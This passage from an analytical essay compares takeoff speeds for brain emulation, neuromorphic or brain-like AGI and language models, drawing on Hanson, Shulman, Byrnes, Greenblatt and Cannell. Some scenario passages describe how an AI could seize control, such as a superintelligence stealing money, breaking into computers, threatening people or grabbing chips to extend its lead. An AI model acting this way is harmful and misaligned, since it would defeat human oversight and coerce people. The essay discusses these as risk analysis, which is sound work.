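The owners can run fewer copies at higher speed, up to a limit set by how well the work of one brain can be spread over many chips. Without that limit, the 2070 machine could run 1,000 people at normal speed, 100 at ten times normal speed, or one at 1,000 times normal speed. Each choice gives 1,000 years of thinking per calendar year.

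The choice can also change from day to day. The owners could run one person at 1,000 times normal speed for two days, long enough for more than five years of study, and then make 1,000 copies of the trained expert. A company that hired 1,000 human beginners would have to wait five years and pay for 1,000 educations.

Even in the world of 2050, emulations might become cheap in less than twenty years. Hanson expects the first successful project to try many ways of simplifying its emulation while checking that it stays sane, and to cut the computing it needs by several orders of magnitude fairly easily. A thousandfold cut would let the same machine run 1,000 emulations instead of one, the same gain as two decades of falling hardware prices. If the project achieved this within three years, emulations would arrive much less gradually than they would through cheaper computers alone.

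Yudkowsky objected that nobody could save that much without understanding the brain's software well enough to write new AI. He argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times as efficient without driving it insane could also make it more intelligent. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so much of the saving would come from removing detail. This disagreement also affects Eth's argument. If most of the gains come from removing needless detail, emulations will quickly become cheap to run without becoming more intelligent. Gains that require understanding the brain's software would come later, but that understanding would weaken the main reason for expecting emulations to improve slowly.

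Developers could also improve an emulated mind by trial and error, without understanding it. They would make random changes to many copies and keep the ones that perform best. Each altered copy needs time to attempt difficult tasks, but at 1,000 times normal speed a year of testing takes about nine hours. The larger obstacle may be moral, because most random changes to a brain do harm, so the project would create many damaged people.

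### Copied researchers

In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman argued that emulations could set off an explosion even though each of them was only as clever as the person it came from. Once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than an engineer's salary, trained people are no longer scarce, and the main limit on research is hardware. He described the process with three quantities:

- *s* is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design.
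- *h* is the amount of hardware the project has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The stock of research *s* then grows at a rate of *h* × *e* per year, and *e* rises with *s*. Shulman didn't specify how quickly *e* rises. One option is to use *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, as Forethought does for AI software. The table shows how long emulated researchers would take to make emulations 1,000 times as efficient on a fixed stock of hardware, assuming that people had already spent 50,000 researcher-years getting the first affordable emulation to work.

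| *r* | Starting with 10,000 emulated researchers | Starting with 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 305 years | 3 years |
| 1 | 35 years | 4 months |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 days |

A hundred times the hardware makes every row a hundred times as fast. The size of the hardware overhang can therefore matter as much as how hard emulations are to improve, but Eth's comparison leaves out the overhang. Shulman thought a government could supply the larger workforce at once by handing over much of the nation's server capacity. These figures don't include time spent waiting for experiments. Hanson also expects the savings to get hard to find after a good start, which would mean that *r* falls.

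A thousandfold gain in efficiency also gives more people or faster people, but not necessarily wiser ones. This may be enough for what Vinge called weak superhumanity. If superintelligence must differ in quality from human thought, the takeoff is unfinished when the table ends, and Eth's doubts about redesigning the brain apply to the rest of the takeoff.

### Hanson's emulation economy

The main objection to the slow label is that cheap copies of emulations could speed up economic growth. Investors can't double the human workforce in a year, but they could add emulations as fast as factories could build computers, and emulations could run the factories. Hanson expects growth to settle at a new, faster rate, as it did after farming and industry began, with the economy doubling within months.

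Emulations would eventually make output double within a year, so Christiano's test depends on whether output had already doubled over the four years before. Suppose emulations gradually become cheaper than human workers in one profession after another, and annual growth runs at 4, 10, 25 and 45% before it reaches 120%. Output multiplies by 2.07 over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If an overhang makes emulations cheap all at once, growth might instead run at 3, 3, 3 and 30% before it jumps to 200%. Output then multiplies by only 1.42 in the first four years, so the takeoff is fast. Either could happen without any emulation being cleverer than the cleverest person scanned. Emulation can therefore be slow when measured by the time to superintelligence and fast when measured by economic growth.

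Hanson did expect some initial delay, perhaps months or years, while sellers gained regulatory approval and people came to accept emulations and reorganised work around them. Shulman replied that a project could earn money without any of that by having emulations create books, music and computer games, then selling these online without saying who had made them. Miller expected the effects to begin even before emulations were cheap, because people would anticipate cheap emulations. Governments might spend trillions of dollars on a race to develop them.

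Whether a takeoff is slow also depends on whose time one measures. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, a takeoff that takes two calendar years would feel like 2,000 years to emulations living through it. They would have a long time to study each new development, while a human parliament might have time to pass only one law about it.

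Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether one project would get far ahead of the others. Hanson doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead, since there are probably only a few ways to emulate a brain and news of a success would attract enormous investment. Shulman answered that the leader could copy a few loyal experts millions of times and have them develop better emulations, at a far lower cost than rivals paid for human staff. Hanson thought this reasoning was economically confused, because the leader would give up rental income on every emulation it kept for research, and rivals with money could invest in research too. He also doubted that copies would stay loyal to one another, given how often twins fight.

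Shulman's strongest reply was that a company that sold its emulations would soon lose sole control of the design, so it could profit more by keeping the design secret for a while and improving it. Whether a year's lead is decisive then depends on how much of that year the leader spends running fast copies. Even if it has them only for the last month, each copy running at 1,000 times normal speed could do about 83 years of work.

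### The second transition

Even if emulations are hard to improve, they may be very good at building a different kind of AI. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine an AI researcher who studies for a hundred years in eight hours, then splits into a million copies that each run at 1,000 times normal speed. In one month they would do about 83 million years of work. Shulman found it hard to believe that they couldn't write a superhuman AI from scratch in that time, especially with working brains to experiment on.

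Hanson had worked in AI and expected the remaining problems to be very hard, though he thought such a wealthy society might solve them. He had also assumed, for the sake of the scenario, that no other form of machine intelligence existed. Shulman's 83 million years may produce less progress than they seem to, because large training runs and new chips still take calendar time. But his point weakens the usual argument for the slow label, because the brain's messy design limits how quickly emulations can improve themselves, but not how quickly AI that they design from scratch can improve itself.

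A scenario with two transitions can have two classes, depending on which transition starts the count. Suppose the first emulation runs in January 2060, emulations complete a de novo AGI in January 2062, and that AGI reaches superintelligence five days later. The takeoff lasts two years if counted from the emulation, which was the first human-level AI, and is moderate by Bostrom's thresholds. It lasts five days if counted from the de novo AGI, which makes it fast. A record of such a scenario should give both figures, because people can prepare during the two years but can do very little during the five days.

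Eth thinks the shift from emulations to de novo AGI would probably be much riskier than the arrival of emulations. He reports that Bostrom seems to prefer getting de novo AGI first, because humanity would then face one dangerous transition instead of two. Eth still prefers to start with emulations. He argues that if people choose able and ethical candidates for scanning, the emulations would have more time and talent than biological humans for making de novo AGI safe. He concedes that a fiercely competitive emulation economy could push firms to skip safeguards.

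### Whether emulation can arrive in time

All of this may not matter if de novo AGI comes first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, argues that de novo AGI almost certainly will come first. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. The most advanced emulation of a whole animal so far is of a tiny worm, and it can move but can't learn. To scan one human brain in a year, a project would need roughly 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers. It would also have to work out the rules by which brain cells change as a person learns, and slight errors in those rules might alter the emulated person's personality.

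The author thinks superintelligent AI could speed this up but couldn't skip the physical work, such as growing neurons, testing the method on mice and slicing the brain. The author estimates that emulation would take about six months after AGI if everything went right the first time, and more likely over a year. Many of the memo's figures are the author's rough calculations, made with Claude's help, and could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The conclusion that emulation will come after AGI is more reliable, because it rests mainly on how little of the work has been done. If that is right, other AI will drive the takeoff and determine its speed, and emulation will arrive during or after it.

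The memo does describe one situation in which emulation could matter: a worldwide moratorium on further AI development that lasts long enough for people to perfect emulation. Its author considers this unlikely, but if it happened, how the emulation route is classified would have practical consequences. The memo's computing figures give some idea of which class it would fall into.

Running one emulation at human speed would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 such emulations, and today's connections between chips would limit each one to about five times human speed. If emulations arrived with these costs and limits, they would change the economy very gradually.

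But $350 million is already within the range of budgets that Sandberg considered, which goes up to a billion dollars, while scanning and neuron models are still far off. If the estimate is roughly right, computing power won't be the last technology to arrive, so the standard reason for expecting a gradual start doesn't apply. Every year that chips get cheaper before scanning and neuron models are ready adds to the number of emulations people could run on the first day. A long moratorium on AI would therefore tend to make the arrival of emulations more sudden, unless it also held back chip production.

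## Neuromorphic and brain-inspired AI: why it is called both slow and fast

Engineers can also work out how brains learn and build something that learns in a similar way, without copying anyone's brain. People call this "neuromorphic" or "brain-inspired" AI, but they use the same names for technologies that would lead to quite different takeoffs.

### Three meanings of "neuromorphic"

Neuromorphic chips work somewhat like nervous tissue. Their artificial neurons mostly stay idle until a signal arrives, and their memory sits next to the circuits that use it, which saves energy. They can run any kind of software, so the hardware alone doesn't determine whether a takeoff is slow or fast. If a company runs a language model on neuromorphic chips with a tenth of the energy, it can run more copies on the same power supply, but the takeoff is still that of a language model.

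Neuromorphic AGI, which borrows key principles of the brain, is too broad a category to label simply as slow or fast. Engineers might copy the way the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories, stores new experiences, and attach the result to a language model. This hybrid would probably improve about as fast as other language models. A system made of dozens of brain mechanisms that its builders only half understand might improve much more slowly.

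Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses the narrower term "brain-like AGI" for AGI with learning algorithms like those of the human brain. It needs no special chips, and he expects it to run on a gaming graphics card.

Few writers give neuromorphic AI a takeoff speed. LessWrong's list of methods that could produce a soft takeoff leaves it out, and Eth's argument about messy architecture is about emulations. The main exception is *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), which gives short durations for takeoff ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff).

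### The case for slow

Anyone who wants to call neuromorphic AI slow has to put the case together from separate claims, most of which are inferences.

| Claim | Basis | What it would slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience advances piecemeal | Byrnes describes dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex; that progress will stay slow is an inference | Mostly the arrival of AGI |
| A messy design is hard to improve | Eth's claim about emulations; extending it to neuromorphic AGI is an inference | Self-improvement after AGI |
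| Learning takes real-time experience | Inference from human childhood | Each training run |
| Factories have to make special chips | Inference | The number of copies |

The first claim is probably true, but it is mainly about timelines. Slow progress in neuroscience lengthens the takeoff only if important discoveries have still not been made when AI reaches human level.

The brain's messiness is less of an obstacle for neuromorphic AI than for emulation, because engineers who borrow principles from the brain can leave out whatever they don't need. They could also enlarge or speed up a system they don't fully understand.

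The need for experience could slow improvement a great deal. If every new design needs twenty years of learning before anyone can judge it, ten rounds of improvement take two centuries. If the AI learns 100 times as fast, each round takes about ten weeks and all ten take two years. Byrnes assumes at least that much speedup, partly from running the AI faster and partly from letting many copies learn in parallel. This is plausible for reading, programming and simulated worlds. It is harder for a robot that has to learn from real objects, because physical events such as a cup falling take the same time however fast the robot thinks.

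The last claim depends on the AI needing neuromorphic chips. Two large systems, Intel's Hala Point (announced in 2024) and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey (announced in August 2025), give an idea of the scale of this hardware. The figures for the machines come from their makers, and those for the brain are common rough estimates.

| System | Neurons | Synapses (connections) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
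| Hala Point, 1,152 chips | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey, 960 chips | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | About 86 billion | About 100 trillion | About 20 watts |

It would take about 43 Darwin Monkeys to match the number of neurons in the human brain, and about 1,000 to match the number of synapses. Those 1,000 machines would use 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much power as the brain. But Intel says its neuromorphic system Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times as fast as a human brain. An artificial neuron is much simpler than a real one, though, and a larger system helps only if its learning algorithm makes good use of the extra size.

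If an AGI could run only on neuromorphic chips, each copy would need hundreds of thousands of them. Chip factories would have to expand before copies could spread, so the economic effects would probably be gradual. This argument fails if the same algorithm also runs on ordinary graphics chips, which companies already own in very large numbers.

### Byrnes's case for fast

Byrnes assumes that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different kind of AI will. *Foom & Doom 1* then argues for a sudden takeoff in roughly these steps:

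1. The cortex proves that a fairly simple design is enough. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The plan for the whole brain has to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.
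2. Training will take very little computing power. His guess is that about one gaming graphics card will be enough both to train a human-level AGI and to run it at human speed.
3. Once the new kind of AI looks relevant to AGI at all, superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. Language models became useful early by imitating human text. A brain-like AI has to work its way up from nothing, so whatever could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. By the time it can do these things, its developers have solved nearly all the hard problems. They can then add neurons, run it faster, make it more curious or let copies share what they learn.
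4. The time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence is therefore 0 to 2 years. At the low end, one training run passes both milestones, perhaps within the same week.
5. None of this requires recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is low, so progress is fast even if nobody applies more optimization power. An AI that does excellent AI research would only shorten the last part of an already short period.
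6. The world gets almost no warning. Developers would rather fix obvious weaknesses than turn an early version into a product, and they don't need revenue to pay for computers. Superintelligence may arrive while they are still testing.

Thirty person-years is a small project that fifteen people could finish in two years. Byrnes contrasts it with the AI 2027 scenario, where he says crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years.

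Byrnes's computing estimates are roughly consistent with one another. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation GPT-4 needed, or at most about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, would need 23 days for that, close to the couple of weeks he predicts. A gaming card a tenth as fast as one H100 would need more than six years, so his estimate of "many months" on a single card implies a total several times smaller. A commenter puts the computation of a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, at least fifteen times Byrnes's figure. Even that would cost only about $200,000, which many groups besides the leading AI companies could afford.

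Byrnes doesn't defend the computing estimate in the essay. The person-years figure is also a guess, which he introduces with "I dunno". His argument for the third step is more substantial, but it relies partly on a comparison with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. Byrnes says DeepMind worked hard to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, then needed very little extra work to make it strongly superhuman.

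Board games are an unusually favourable case, though. AlphaZero could play a practically unlimited number of games at almost no cost, and the rules determined exactly who had won. An AI learning to run a company has to wait months for results, and its failures are expensive. This is a good reason to doubt that training would be as quick in every field, but a weaker objection to the claim that the same algorithm could keep learning beyond human level.

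### Byrnes's scenario by each criterion

This takeoff can count as fast by most of the criteria, but three of the five can also give a different answer.

| Criterion | Byrnes's scenario | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0 to 2 years from the first signs of relevance to superintelligence | Fast or moderate by Bostrom's thresholds |
| Growth in world output | No four-year doubling before superintelligence | Fast if output then doubles within a year; otherwise no takeoff |
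| Smoothness | Obscure research software is followed almost at once by superintelligence | Abrupt, at least for outsiders |
| Lead of one project | A small group gets there first, in an unprepared world | Local |
| Share of cognitive tasks that AI can do | Language models may pass 20% long before the new AI takes over the rest | Possibly slow |

Bostrom's takeoff starts at human level, which comes after the start of Byrnes's two years, so Bostrom's interval is shorter and could be a matter of days. But if developers need a year to get from human level to superintelligence, the takeoff, however shocking it would feel, is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

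The last row is the most surprising. Davidson's measure counts all AI, whatever algorithms it uses. Suppose language models can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028 and later stall at 60%, and brain-like AI becomes able to do the rest within a few months in 2048. Davidson's interval would last 20 years, although nearly everything that worries Byrnes would happen in the last few months. If language models had also doubled world output over four of those years, the takeoff would also be slow by Christiano's test. Byrnes doesn't expect such growth, but someone could accept his account of brain-like AGI and still expect it.

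The takeoff might not look abrupt to the developers, who could watch the AI climb steadily through human level during a three-week training run.

The classification as local is less certain than it seems. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people or groups to be able to train superintelligence once they know the method, because training needs so few chips. If the first group publishes its method when it starts training, a competitor might be only weeks behind. Byrnes thinks the first AI could still extend its lead by taking over chips and using them to get more. He also thinks the group could deliberately slow down only if it kept its algorithms secret and had a long lead, and that this would add months at best. One project would therefore dominate only if it kept its method secret or if a lead of a few weeks were enough.

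The need for physical supplies could delay the effects of a highly capable AI. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that even a superintelligence would need factories and long supply chains, and that developing technology to avoid them would take at least a year of real experiments. Byrnes replies that it could earn or steal money, break into computers, and pay or threaten people to do what it wanted. His reply is reasonable for gaining control, which requires far fewer goods than doubling the world's output.

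### Whether someone would have found it already

Christiano's argument from competition applies to step 1, because if a much better kind of AI were within reach, some well-funded company should have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be enormously profitable. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He adds the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians haven't solved despite a million-dollar prize. A problem can take a very long time to solve even if its solution turns out to be simple.

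The suitcase and the baseball bat don't support Byrnes's argument much. Few people were spending serious money on improving either, and Christiano expects easy ideas to remain in such areas. The Riemann Hypothesis is a better example, because many of the best mathematicians have worked on it. Byrnes says researchers have also spent decades and billions of dollars on the brain's learning algorithm without success. Their failure shows that the problem is hard, but it is no reason to think that solving it will make everything else easy.

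Engineers may also have found much of the answer without recognising it. One commenter quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several quite different designs for language models perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that design matters less than scale. Another reader replies that these designs might all have the same limitation because they share an approach. The evidence fits both explanations. It makes it less likely that a small change to today's designs will produce the enormous gain Byrnes expects, but he expects that gain to come from a different learning algorithm.

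### Greenblatt's argument for a slower takeoff

The most detailed reply on the post's page is by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He accepts that a new kind of AI might replace language models, but expects people to build a worse version first. Developers could combine that version with language models, so the new AI might continue the existing trend or change its slope without a sudden jump.

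Greenblatt also expects the new method to work first at a huge scale. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He expects this even if the method has a simple core, since the core of modern language models could be explained in a 30-page guide, and they still took years of research to reach their present level.

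Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power raised AlphaZero by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players, where 2 above the median is better than about 98% of them. He expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI reaches the level of top human experts in general. On his scale, a strongly superhuman level is 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled human. The table shows how many chips it would take to cover that distance if the training time and the algorithms stayed the same.

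| Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Increase needed | Chips needed if the skilled version trains on 10 | Chips needed if it trains on 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 240 | 2.4 million |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 5,600 | 56 million |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 380,000 | 3.8 billion |

If Byrnes is right about computing power, a large company could make the jump immediately in the first two rows and perhaps in the third. If the first working version already fills a data centre, nobody will have enough chips, and progress will have to wait for new hardware or better algorithms. How much computing power the first working version uses is therefore one of the main cruxes, although neither writer can measure it yet.

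Byrnes challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name something that would slow the new AI down while still letting it be impressive. Greenblatt answers that the first version might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, while already outdoing them at some tasks. If its algorithms improved as fast as those of language models, which become about six times as efficient each year, a thousandfold improvement would take almost four years.

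Byrnes has two replies. The first is that once people understand the brain in outline, they can look up the details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang". In July 2026 he added that much of the long series of efficiency gains in language models came from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing, which brain-like AGI wouldn't share. The second reply seems stronger, because researchers would still have to work out which details in the papers matter and test them.

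They also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could train brain-like AI partly on human text, as they do with language models, and get something useful earlier than by copying the brain exactly. Byrnes thinks such training would do harm. A person who automatically repeated whatever she had heard others say in the same situation would probably understand less, because she would no longer stop to ask what they meant. But developers wouldn't have to build in such a crude reflex. They would try many mixtures of imitation and brain-like learning and keep any that worked better than language models alone. A single successful mixture would give the world a weaker version of brain-like AI to learn from.

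Another commenter asks why the missing design should be one insight rather than, for example, twenty. Evolution works by small changes, so each of the twenty must have been useful to some animal. If twelve are enough to make the AI relevant and the other eight take three person-years each, the remaining work is 24 person-years, which is within Byrnes's range. If the eight take 100 person-years each, the remaining work is 800 person-years, or 40 years for a team of 20 people. Byrnes replies that an incomplete set may be useful to an animal without doing anything that language models can't already do. That is possible, but his estimate requires nearly all of the twenty to be in place before anyone is impressed.

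Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version of the scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He would go a little higher out of deference to people who disagree. This estimate doesn't cover Byrnes's whole range, which includes slower takeoffs, such as one lasting eighteen months. Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

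His own forecast for takeoff was six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. The two forecasts overlap between six months and two years. Within that range, Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree more about how much warning there will be than about how long takeoff will last. Greenblatt expects large companies to be using powerful and expensive systems beforehand, while Byrnes expects almost nobody to have noticed.

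Greenblatt also counts the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence for his side, favouring it by about 2 to 1. That ratio is fair against the view that no AI will earn much before superintelligence. The evidence is weaker against Byrnes, who expects language models to improve and become far more widespread, but expects the dangerous AI to come from a different approach.

### Cannell and the efficiency of the brain

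In LessWrong posts from 2022 and 2023, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued that the brain is already close to the physical limits on how efficiently anything can compute. If he is right, no computer could run a million genius-level minds on the power that one human brain uses.

A simple calculation seems to show the opposite, but Cannell argues that it compares the brain with the wrong minimum energy. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. If a 20-watt brain handles 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic signals a second, each signal uses 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, almost 70 million times that minimum. Cannell's reasons are that a synapse does more than erase a bit, that reliable computing needs a safety margin against random noise, and that carrying signals along the brain's wiring takes much of the energy.

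Even if he is right, energy is cheap enough that the limit may not matter much. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a brain's power costs a fifth of a cent per hour. A machine that used 1,000 times as much would cost $2 an hour in electricity, far less than an expert earns. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that efficient hardware is only one of many ways for AI to surpass people. Computers already outperform people in many fields without being more efficient than brains.

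A reader who mostly agrees with Cannell raises a more serious problem for the gaming card. The brain has an enormous number of connections, including many long ones, so a signal can get from any neuron to any other in a few steps. Graphics chips are very good at arithmetic but much worse at moving data this way. The reader cites an estimate from o3, an OpenAI model, that matching the brain's data traffic would take about 5,000 modern graphics chips, but says he hasn't checked it.

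The estimate is weak evidence, but if it is right, one human-speed AGI would cost $10,000 an hour at $2 per processor per hour, and a data centre with 100,000 processors could run only 20 of them. Small groups could hardly compete, and the first economic effects would be limited. Byrnes's guess can be right only if an AI can do the brain's useful work with far fewer connections or far less traffic between them. Cannell's argument therefore makes a takeoff in a basement less likely, but it doesn't settle how fast a company with many chips could improve its AI.

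### Language models and the mathematics of 2026

Byrnes's scenario depends on language models falling short of superintelligence. If they reach it first, brain-like AGI arrives too late to determine the speed of takeoff. *Foom & Doom 1* states this premise without arguing for it. In 2025 Greenblatt gave only about a 30% chance, without much confidence, that superintelligence would come basically from scaling up language models, so he didn't reject the premise either.

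Byrnes gives some of his reasons in a later essay, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). Language models learn first by imitating text and then by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes argues that imitation still supplies most of their ability. Even if reinforcement learning took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns.

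However, a small amount of information can have a large effect. Suppose a proof takes twenty correct steps. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will succeed once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, which in practice means never. If reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes uses similar numbers and says that such a model hasn't found a new kind of solution. That may be right as a description of how the model learns, but for takeoff it matters more that the model can now prove something it couldn't before.

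Mathematics is a natural test of the premise because an open problem has no published solution to copy. Byrnes discusses language models' results on two such problems. The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs of points on a plane can be the same distance apart. The Jacobian conjecture is about when a certain kind of algebraic transformation must have an inverse of the same kind. He accepts the results but thinks they added little new knowledge. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the unit distance solution using ideas they already had. He compares this with the 200 years it took people to get from no number theory to the Langlands program, a vast network of ideas connecting different parts of mathematics.

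He says the model's reasoning on the Jacobian conjecture wasn't public, as far as he knew, and mathematicians were still somewhat puzzled about how it had found the answer. The result is therefore hard to use as evidence for either side.

The results refute the claim that language models can only repeat solutions people have already written down. They are much weaker evidence that the models can build a new field or run a company for years. Mathematics suits language models unusually well, since there is a lot of human work to imitate and computers can check many of the answers. But Byrnes sets a very high standard. Hardly any individual mathematician has built something like the Langlands program, and an AI could transform AI research without doing so.

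His 2026 statements also make the premise hard to test. He no longer says that language models will plateau, and compares them with chess engines, which keep getting better at chess without becoming able to do everything else. He still thinks language models will never be able to figure things out over long periods as people can, but admits that it is "tricky" to turn this into concrete predictions. He is confident that they couldn't wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but that prediction could only be proved wrong too late to be useful. A better test is his earlier example of an AI that founds a company and builds it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

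A second test would be whether models can keep building on their own discoveries. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a commenter points to methods that Sakana AI published in February 2026 for quickly adding new knowledge to a language model. Byrnes expects a model that keeps training on its own conclusions to learn its mistakes too, and to get worse in the long run. Storing a document is much easier than telling which of one's own ideas are right, so the Sakana methods don't settle whether he is correct. A series of mathematical results, each relying on concepts the model had invented for the previous one, would be much stronger evidence against him.

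Language models could also invent the AI that reaches superintelligence, even if they never reach it themselves. Byrnes expects them to be only useful tools in that research, like search engines or programming software. This is harder to believe now that METR attributes most of a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic to AI. If Byrnes is wrong, the length of the takeoff could depend on its starting point, as it would if emulations built a de novo AGI. The takeoff would be longer if counted from human-level language models than if counted from brain-like AGI.
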